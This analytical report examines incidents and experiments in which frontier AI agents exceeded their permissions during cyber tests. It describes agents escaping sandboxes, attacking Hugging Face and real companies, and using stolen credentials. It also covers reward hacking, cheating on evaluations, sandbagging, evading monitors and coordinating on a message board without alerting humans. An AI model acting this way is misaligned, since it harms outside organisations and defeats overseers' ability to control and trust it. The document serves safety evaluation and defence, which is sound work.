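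The network had the same weaknesses when GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it, but Sol never managed to use them under those test conditions. Whether a flaw is usable therefore depends on the agent as well as the target. Extra attempts help an agent get into targets that are already within its ability, but it needs greater skill to reach harder ones. A low price per attempt matters little if the model is too weak. A 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker Claude model.

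Between these extremes, persistence and skill can partly replace each other. An operator can't tell from an agent's past failures whether the agent was unlucky, lacked the skill, or had nothing to find. If the operator switches to a stronger model, they have to reconsider all three explanations.

### Unsolved tasks and reasoning budgets

OpenAI's ExploitGym runs show what persistent agents may do when the intended target doesn't yield. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 93% of those discussed on the message board, and the other 700 made up 7%. Dividing each share by the number of tasks in the group gives the relative chance that a given task appeared on the board:

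(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one that some model had solved. Even if they discussed every unsolved task, they discussed only about 15 of the other 700.

The ratio is strong evidence that agents went looking for help when they were stuck, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a task being impossible. An agent that solves its task stops working, while one with an unsolvable task keeps going until its budget runs out, so it has more time to probe its surroundings and find the board. An unsolved task may also be very hard rather than impossible. Agents also picked up ideas from each other on the board, so a few early messages about unsolved tasks could have led other agents to discuss them too.

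Participation in the message board also rose with the reasoning budget. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up on ExploitGym tasks and, over time, turned more often to methods outside the bounds of the test. Some of the budgets were far larger than any in OpenAI's commercial products because OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do.

A larger budget can raise the risk in two ways that are hard to separate. In the route model, it raises the chance that a try succeeds by giving the agent more attempts at an exploit. It also raises the chance that the agent tries at all, because the agent has more time to exhaust the permitted methods and start considering forbidden ones. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving agents the same number of tokens on solvable and impossible tasks and continuing each run after the task is done. OpenAI's figures come from runs that it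 designed to measure hacking ability.

An ordinary job can become impossible too, as OpenAI's spreadsheet task did in May. The overnight agent would face a similar problem if a test it had to repair needed a file from a blocked website. Its operator could reduce the risk by letting the agent report that it was stuck and stop, and by making sure that the stop command works. In Anthropic's fourth incident, that command did not work.

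### How often it happened

AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's, but that doesn't mean AISI's agents were 1,900 times as dangerous.

AISI counted any unsanctioned action against real people or organizations, successful or not, while Anthropic counted only runs in which Claude got into an outside organization's systems. The main event in AISI's most serious case was a refused code change, which Anthropic would not have counted.

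The runs differed even more. All of AISI's agents could act on the open internet. Anthropic counted 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access, but most of the company's hacking tests have no internet connection. If only 1,000 of the 141,006 runs had actually been connected, for example, the rate among those 1,000 would have been 0.6%.

The break-in rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic's later search covered 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. Dividing the seven runs with break-ins by that total gives a rate almost 3,000 times lower than the first one, although the agents had done nothing differently. The first review had also missed one run, whereas AISI had only 122 runs to examine and used both automated scanning and expert review.

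The 8.2% average also depends on which models AISI tested and how many runs each had. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their combined 44. The runs weren't fully independent, because some agents used what earlier ones had left on GitHub.

A more useful figure would be the rate among runs in which an agent met an obstacle and had a forbidden way around it. Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident comes close to measuring this, because the exercise had no solution inside the permitted scope. The recreation's 80% rate of severely harmful actions and the 0.004% figure both come from hacking tests of Claude models, and they probably differ mostly because of the share of runs that contained both an obstacle and a forbidden way around it.

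Neither AISI's rate nor Anthropic's describes ordinary deployment, because the agents were instructed to attack something and ran without misuse filters. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its commercial models would have blocked its three main incidents, and that Claude Code's separate checks on autonomous actions would have blocked two of them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its tests, so AISI's rate no longer describes its own testing either. But ordinary agents are far more numerous, and they have things that agents in a cyber range usually lack, such as real credentials and access to a company's working systems.

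OpenAI used 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company to simulate how its agents behave in a setting closer to everyday work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 higher-severity flags for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, or about 0.06% and 0.13%. At these rates, a company running 1,000 similar tasks a day would see four or five flags a week with Astra and nine with Sol.

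Those figures also need careful interpretation, because agents may behave differently if they suspect a test, and a flag doesn't necessarily mean that an agent broke into anything. Some flagged actions would still count as exceeding permissions. In one case, Astra extracted a service's credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it bypassed an application's access controls to create users directly in a database. Astra was the stronger hacker and had fewer than half as many flags as Sol overall, but it was flagged more often for searching for credentials.

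## Whether an agent tries

GPT-6 Astra is a stronger hacker than GPT-5.6 Sol but drew fewer flags. This supports the main rival to the claim about hacking skill, which is that agents differ in propensity, or how often they attempt a forbidden action when they have the chance. Every leading model of late 2026 can exploit a weak password or adapt a published exploit, and most of the year's incidents outside OpenAI required little more. If all the agents have the necessary skill, skill can't explain why only some of them exceed their permissions.

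Testing the idea means holding skill constant while something else changes. Anthropic did this by replaying its own incidents.

### Replaying incidents with edited evidence

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a method in which researchers cut off the record of an incident at a chosen action, edit what the model has seen, and let the same model continue many times. An AI grader checks whether it still takes the harmful action. The model has the same skill and the same route available in every replay, so the edit should account for any difference in its behavior. But the record still contains everything the model did before the cut, and a model that has already started on a harmful path may simply keep going.

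Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly the same as its fictional target's. The researchers made three separate edits to the record of this attack.

| Edit | Any action against the real site | More than reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Domain record showing a business several years old | 67% | 17% |
| Notice from the site that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| Operator's note forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

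The domain record made almost no difference because Opus 4.7 already accepted that the site was real. When the researchers asked, it said 75% of the time that it had authorization. When they then asked who had authorized it, it always admitted that its actions were not permitted.

Mythos 5 was harder to deter. The researchers replayed the moment just before it committed to uploading its malicious package, and added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate details. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, with or without the signs. An outright statement that the server was live on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, although in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

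The timing of a warning mattered as much as its content. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had worked for one turn since reading it, and in 40% when it had worked for three. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

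A later study of Mythos 5's attack on the GitHub project found the same effect. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Anthropic edited the model's notes to warn that its actions could harm real people. Adding this warning before the attack began cut the share of replays in which the model started it from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when the researchers added explicit evidence that the developers were real.

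Momentum, the tendency to continue a plan already adopted, is a concern for unattended runs, where an agent may be hundreds of steps past its last instruction. In the experiments, the reminders came after the model had already adopted a harmful plan, so the results don't show that an instruction given at the start would lose its effect as quickly.

The internal research model stopped attacking when it recognized a real company, but this apparently greater restraint may have been partly luck. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten turns in only 5.5% of cases. When the researchers added an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

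### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to a setup failure. ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests* quotes the company's statement that when Claude reached real systems, it "treated them as part of the exercise." Outside experts also blamed the setup. Jake Moore of the security company ESET told ITPro that it was a clear design fault and that the focus should be on permissions. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, by Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, reports that Ciaran Martin, the former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said many people in cybersecurity would see the error as sloppy.

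By the end of August, Anthropic was describing a failure of operational security and two problems with the models. It said only that the models "may have" interpreted evidence in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. In September it dropped most of that caution, and said it should not have relied on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

One experiment strongly supports the change. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled about 1% that way in its reasoning. So the model could recognize the evidence but failed to do so while pursuing its plan. When questioned shortly after it committed to the package, it acknowledged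 a possible real-world impact in up to 88% of answers, but by the time it published the package, it almost never did.

This doesn't prove that Mythos 5 lied. Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal state gave only weak hints of hidden doubt, and the company found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. For prevention, though, it matters that Mythos 5 didn't act like an honestly mistaken agent. Such an agent would stop when it saw good evidence that a target was real, but Mythos 5 explained good evidence away and reliably stopped only when the evidence left no room for doubt.

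The misconfiguration still explains why the agents could get out, but not why they used the opportunity as they did.

### Eight models in the same situation

Replays start from another model's behavior or from a run that has already gone wrong. To see what models do from the beginning, Anthropic built simulated scenarios in which an AI auditor creates the environment and tries to draw out bad behavior. In one, the agent gets a CTF that can't be solved within the permitted scope. In another, it gets ordinary programming, data or server-management work that it can't finish without probing or breaking its sandbox. The table shows how often each model took a severely harmful action in the CTF and how often it tried to escape in the other scenario.

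| Model | Severely harmful action in the CTF | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Hacking skill predicts these figures poorly. Mythos 5.1 beat Mythos 5 at exploiting Firefox, yet it took severely harmful actions less than half as often and never tried to leave its sandbox. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to attempt an escape, but Sonnet 4.6, an older and smaller model, ranks higher in Anthropic's own chart. Of all these experiments, the tests in the second column come closest to the overnight agent's situation, because their tasks had nothing to do with hacking.

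A model's propensity can also vary by scenario. Mythos 5.1 scored 33% in one scenario and 0% in the other. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models started the attack in 0 to 13% of runs in the GitHub replays, compared with 83% for Mythos 5.

The absolute rates are less reliable than the comparisons, because an auditor that pushes for bad behavior will find more of it than an ordinary task would, and nobody knows how often real work produces the same conditions. In every CTF run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of its surroundings was fake. Mythos 5 sometimes accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people were bots. A model that attacks only what it correctly believes to be simulated is less worrying, but the real incidents began when models misjudged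 what was simulated.

### What training rewards

Skill doesn't explain these differences, but training might. AI developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. If the model finds an unintended way to earn the reward, which researchers call reward hacking, training strengthens that behavior too.

In one example OpenAI gives from the training that led to its July intrusion, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could only give the library inputs and observe the outputs. The agent found a flaw that let it write files where the hidden library was stored, copied the library exactly and received the reward. OpenAI's review found that various kinds of cheating increased over the training runs behind the incident, and that out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure increased during one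 of them. Most of the cheating was milder, such as finding answers on public websites.

A rise during training doesn't prove that the rewards caused it, because the model was also becoming more capable and might have noticed more openings. To test the cause more directly, Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 on 80 real training environments that models could cheat on. It then put this version and eight ordinary models, including Mythos 5, into a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, with exploits easy enough that skill would not limit any of them. The specially trained version attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while the ordinary models never did.

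This is the clearest evidence for the rival explanation. All of the models could have carried out the attack, but only the one previously rewarded for cheating did. The result also qualifies Mythos 5's bad record, since it did not attempt the attack here despite being so willing in the CTF.

Training can also discourage a model from working around obstacles. Anthropic builds tasks that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible, and rewards the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early tasks of this kind and another without them, and released the version without them, partly because staff found it much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later comparison of versions that branched from the same midpoint in training, one trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, while the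 released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1.

### What the harness changes

An operator usually can't retrain a model but can choose its harness and instructions. OpenAI measured its hundredfold reduction in attempts to compromise infrastructure in experiments comparing a commercial product's harness and standing instructions with the short, generic instructions it uses for research models.

In the route model, a change of that size would outweigh a large gain in skill. If the two easier routes are closed and 90% of exploit attempts succeed, that change would cut the risk from 0.9% to about 0.009%.

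OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. It gives the ratio without the underlying rates or the number of runs, and says the propensity "can" drop this far, which may describe the best case. It also attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one part of its report and to the harness for Codex, its coding agent, in another. The experiment changed the harness and the instructions together, so it can't show how much either contributed. Operators who build their own harness and write a two-line prompt have no reason to expect the same reduction.

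### The reasons agents gave at OpenAI

The agents that attacked Hugging Face left a large record of their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack, and over 90% of them quickly joined in.

The investigators had AI agents classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

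| Stated reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications in detail. They separately used between 10 and 30 transcripts to examine whether agents understood that the attack was unintended. Agents often wrote that it was out of scope, and none in the sample concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Quotations support the finding that most agents knew they were out of bounds well, but the sample is small.

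Some agents held back. One recognized another agent's uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and decided to stay out of the attack. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using stolen credentials. A third, while taking part in a break-in, considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset and asked the board for consent. Another agent involved in the break-in vetoed the email as social engineering, and the third agent obeyed. No agent tried to alert a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it. One of these dismissed the idea because reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

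This record fits the rival explanation less well than Anthropic's experiments do. Nearly every agent on the board was eventually willing, so willingness can't explain much of the difference between them. Participation jumped only after a skilled agent had shown that the attack could work, so skill helped make the others willing, or at least gave them a reason to join.

### Cheating in AISI's tests

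The incidents come from a few models under unusual conditions. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers a broader range of hacking tests. It defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that reaches the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. An AI monitor read the full record of each attempt. AISI checked the monitor against examples that people had identified, and treats the results as minimum rates because the monitor may miss some cases.

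All five models tried to cheat in some attempts without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, though five models are too few to rule out a modest trend. AISI concluded that the details of training matter a great deal.

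The definition is also broad enough to include both searching the web for a solution and attacking the machine the model runs on. In the most serious case, a faulty setup had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. The attempt failed, but AISI says it might have succeeded against a less secure design.

Asking the models afterwards was a poor way to detect any of this, because they did not consistently admit what they had tried and described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their reasoning wasn't enough either, because they often cheated without discussing it. Anthropic ran into a related problem when it tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which described everything as simulated, and about 50% when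 it could not.

### The argument over "rogue"

Many headlines described the agents that attacked Hugging Face as having gone rogue. Stokel-Walker reports two experts' views of the word. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejects it. He says the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it," and that it did so by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, thinks the word fits if it means behavior far outside what OpenAI intended. He doesn't use it to mean that the model had developed malicious goals of its own.

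The two agree about malice, so much of their dispute is about vocabulary, but they differ on whether the agent was following its instructions. Hobbhahn says hacking another company was clearly an unacceptable way to finish the task. Evidence published a month later supports him, since the prompts required agents to use one specific flaw and many agents wrote that the attack was out of scope.

A model can pursue a goal without using every means of reaching it. Anthropic's models had similar goals in the same impossible capture-the-flag challenge, but their rates of severe harm ranged from 12% to 82%. So even if agents simply pursue whatever task they get, as Woodward describes, that doesn't establish the main claim about hacking skill, which is that any agent that is skilled enough and stuck for long enough will eventually break out.

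### Willingness without an opening

Defenders of the claim about hacking skill can accept all of these results and still argue that an agent that tries may fail. The agent that attacked OpenAI's package server on May 8 failed, as did the small models that tried guessing administrator logins in the database experiment. Anthropic's propensity tests can't show how much willingness matters compared with skill, since most of them simulate the results of the agent's actions or deliberately make the exploits easy.

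In the route model's tightly configured environment, the risk starts at 0.1%. If the agent always tried an exploit but still succeeded only 10% of the time, the risk would rise to 5%. If it still rarely tried but succeeded 90% of the time, the risk would be 0.9%. With both changes, it would be 45%. Willingness has the larger effect here because it starts so low, but the risk is zero if either factor is zero.

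Willingness is also easier to change than ability, so it is a weak safeguard. One note from an operator lowered Opus 4.7's rate from 69% to zero, and messages from other agents helped draw hundreds of agents into an attack that many of them recognized as wrong. Anyone who can get text to an agent may be able to make it more or less willing. A prompt can't give a model an ability it lacks, though it can supply a method that someone else has worked out.

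It is also hard to show that a model rarely tries to exceed its permissions. A model that makes no attempt in 150 test runs could still have a true attempt rate of nearly 2%. A company that gave it 1,000 similar opportunities might then see about 20 attempts, all of which it could have stopped by closing the security gap.

An agent that tries to exceed its permissions but lacks the skill at least leaves evidence. If the overnight agent spent hours sending malformed requests to its proxy, the proxy's log would record them, and the company could act before switching to a model whose requests worked.

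## What a test of hacking skill can show about an agent's limits

A company choosing a model for the overnight agent might feel safer with one that does badly on hacking tests. The reasoning behind that preference is an argument from inability:

1. The agent fails tests of hacking skill.
2. The tests drew out all the skill it has.
3. Exceeding its permissions requires that skill.
4. So the agent will stay within its permissions.

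The conclusion follows if the first three statements are true. The argument is attractive because nobody has to predict how the agent will behave when it gets stuck.

AI developers have also treated a model's limitations as evidence of safety. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets rules for handling dangerous capabilities, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. This claim covered only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It did not cover smaller violations, such as using a colleague's token. The framework still lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims that could show that a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, won't cause severe harm.

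### Whether the best models still fail

GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its internal capture-the-flag test because its models scored too close to the maximum. A test like that can't support the argument that a leading model lacks the skill to exceed its permissions, though it may still support that argument for a small or old model.

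Harder tests still produce failures. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduces Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 challenges modeled on components of OpenAI's own systems. For each one, the agent gets the source code and must find and exploit a flaw. All but one of the flaws were zero-days.

| Target | Challenges | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtimes (programs that run other code) | 5 | 1 | 4 |
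| File parsers | 14 | 0 | 5 |
| Outgoing network proxies | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The last row resembles the overnight agent's situation more closely than most hacking benchmarks do. Sol failed all three challenges, but three are too few for a company to conclude that Sol can't get past a proxy. A model able to beat 30% of such proxies would still fail all three about a third of the time. The result also went out of date quickly, since OpenAI's next major model beat one of the three challenges.

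### Whether the tests drew out the agent's full skill

Astra's browser exploit shows how a time limit can hide an agent's skill. OpenAI's experts supervised the attempt for safety but gave the model no ideas. Astra worked with up to 64 helper agents and took 29 hours to build its first working exploit, so a test that ended after a day would have recorded a failure. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the released version's protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the exploit.

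OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to set models up. It tests with the strongest settings and uses a version of the model that almost never refuses. Otherwise, a model may score low partly because it refuses to try, as GPT-5.2 probably did when tested on escaping from containers.

A model could also fail a test deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on tests, it did so without the company's monitors noticing. Evaluators therefore can't count on catching a model that sandbags, and its scores would look the same as those of a model that lacked the skill. The result doesn't show that Astra would sandbag without being told to.

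The *Preparedness Framework* says evaluators can either find a testing method that overcomes sandbagging or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's skill. The second option is prudent, but it means crediting the model with skill that the test did not reveal, so a failing score provides much less reassurance than it seemed to.

### Whether exceeding permissions requires the skill

The agents at PocketOS and the university lab exceeded their permissions in ways that a hacking test does not measure. Even in environments that specialists have recently tightened, an agent can get out through a mistake in the settings. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September, two months after the Hugging Face intrusion, a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system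 that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later.

That model needed some technical knowledge to notice and use the mistake, but not the ability to build a browser exploit. A failing score on ExploitBench would therefore have been a poor reason to expect it to stay offline.

Whether an agent needs hacking skill to exceed its permissions depends mainly on its environment, so a test of the model alone can't show that it does. The company would also have to check for open connections, stray credentials, excess rights, and people the agent could talk into helping.

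An agent that passes every hacking test may still stay within its permissions because it has no reason to exceed them, because it respects the limits, or because its sandbox has no flaw it can use.

### The levels at which developers act

OpenAI uses hacking tests to decide which precautions a model needs. Its framework sets two levels of cybersecurity capability.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
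|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Security controls, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

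Both levels cover agents acting on their own as well as misuse by people. The entry for High warns that a model that could bypass sandboxes or monitoring, and could also work autonomously for a long time, might undermine OpenAI's ability to control all other risks.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High level vague and the Critical level extremely high. The July intrusion partly supports that criticism. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. In September the company rated Astra, which had no part in the intrusion, as Critical. So agents had already used zero-days to leave a test environment and enter another company before OpenAI gave any model its top rating. The scale measures the potential for catastrophe, so a rating below Critical does not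 mean that an agent is unable to get out of its environment.

In Irregular's separate tests, Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's experts had watched Astra break a browser and an operating system that they considered hardened. The two results are compatible because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the targets differed. Under the framework, the final rating is a judgment based on all the evidence.

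OpenAI's safety framework had not kept up with its models. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting it on August 18, eleven days after saying it could not rule out that level for Astra. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. It had paused some training for two weeks, and it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards against misuse and against unauthorized actions by the model.

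Anthropic, by contrast, set no formal threshold for hacking skill in its scaling policy and instead assessed the skill continually, according to its February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6. In a separate report on sabotage, the company assessed the danger of a model acting on its own, considering the model's inclinations and the company's safeguards as well as the model's abilities. It judged that risk to be very low but not negligible.

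The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has separate thresholds for the two dangers, and a model could reach one without reaching the other. A model reaches the cybersecurity threshold, which concerns misuse, if it helps attackers enough to add substantially to the expected harm from major attacks. The threshold for a model acting on its own depends on whether it understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, to undermine human control.

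### Weighing means, motive and opportunity

METR's Frontier Risk Report examines whole companies instead of single models. Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, METR assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any person's knowledge or permission, and keep it going if the company tried to stop it.

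According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as it is when looking for software flaws. They were significantly weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. Most hacking benchmarks give quick, clear feedback, so they test the kind of work agents do best.

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power. But an ordinary task can still give an agent a reason to seek more resources. In an example from 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular AI model through an account that had no credit left. Opus 4.6 noted that the scorer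 checked only the output, then used a different model that someone online was offering for free.

An agent's opportunity to exceed its limits depended largely on how much access staff gave it. 80,000 Hours says that most people who use agents at technology companies give them the user's permissions and let them act without asking for approval. AI companies may be more careful, but unless they are much stricter, some of their agents can do whatever a researcher there can, including starting a job on the company's cloud computers without exploiting a security flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI controlled access to model weights, the files that contain a trained model, more tightly by requiring two people to approve it. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of no such protection at Meta.

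METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they could not have hidden a sizable one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

This conclusion also relies on agents' limited abilities, mainly their weakness at stealth and strategy. A company that looked only at ExploitGym scores would have missed the access that made a small deployment possible and the weaknesses that kept the deployment from lasting.

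METR expected the reassuring part to weaken within months, and some of it has. In July, agents ran tools from a base outside OpenAI for several days before Hugging Face shut them out, although for most of that time they did not have to survive a determined search. METR had also thought companies could probably monitor agents by reading their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating thoughts in its reasoning and can sometimes evade internal monitors when told to try.

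The assessment was limited because any company could withdraw without METR disclosing it, and each could remove non-public information about itself. METR admits that it needs good relations with the companies and set a fairly high bar for contesting those removals. But the companies could not veto the final report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements.

### When a failed test is worth having

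When an agent fails a hacking test, a company learns most if it has already closed the easier routes, so that hacking is the only way the agent could exceed its permissions. In the route model, removing an agent's ability to exploit flaws would barely reduce how often it exceeds its permissions in the loosely configured environment, but would prevent it entirely in the tightly configured one.

The company running the overnight agent learns even more by testing the agent against the company's own setup. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet from its research systems, get past security boundaries and contact agents they should be isolated from, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company could do this on a smaller scale by giving the model a copy of its sandbox and proxy and a full night to try to get out. If the model fails, that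 is evidence about the settings as well as the model's skill, because the model could also have used an open path or a forgotten key to get out without an exploit. The evidence no longer holds once the company changes the settings or switches to a stronger model.

If the agent escapes during the test, the company can no longer assume that it is unable to. The company has to fix the weakness and rely more on monitoring and on the agent's restraint. It can't infer from the result how often the agent would try to escape during ordinary work, because the agent was told to try in the test.

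### Why evaluators still test skill

Evaluators can reply that tests of skill, despite their gaps, are easier to score and more stable than tests of willingness. A program can check whether an agent retrieved a flag, but someone has to read the record to judge whether the agent knowingly exceeded its permissions. Willingness also shifts with small changes in wording. For example, a note from one operator was enough to stop Opus 4.7 from attacking a real website. When METR assessed motive, it gave little weight to benchmarks of willingness and drew instead on real incidents, cheating in its own tests and what companies' training rewarded.

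An agent that suspects it is being tested can pretend to be restrained, but it can't produce a working exploit without the skill to do so. OpenAI warns that the absence of misbehavior in its alignment tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable, partly because the model may recognize the tests.

This defense of the tests is good when an agent succeeds but much weaker when it fails, because the agent may have run out of time, had a poor harness or held back. The argument from inability depends entirely on failures. The tests also save less effort than they used to. A quick automated test can still show that a model has basic hacking skill, but to show that a model could not break the released version of the browser, an evaluator would have to give it at least as much time and help as Astra had.
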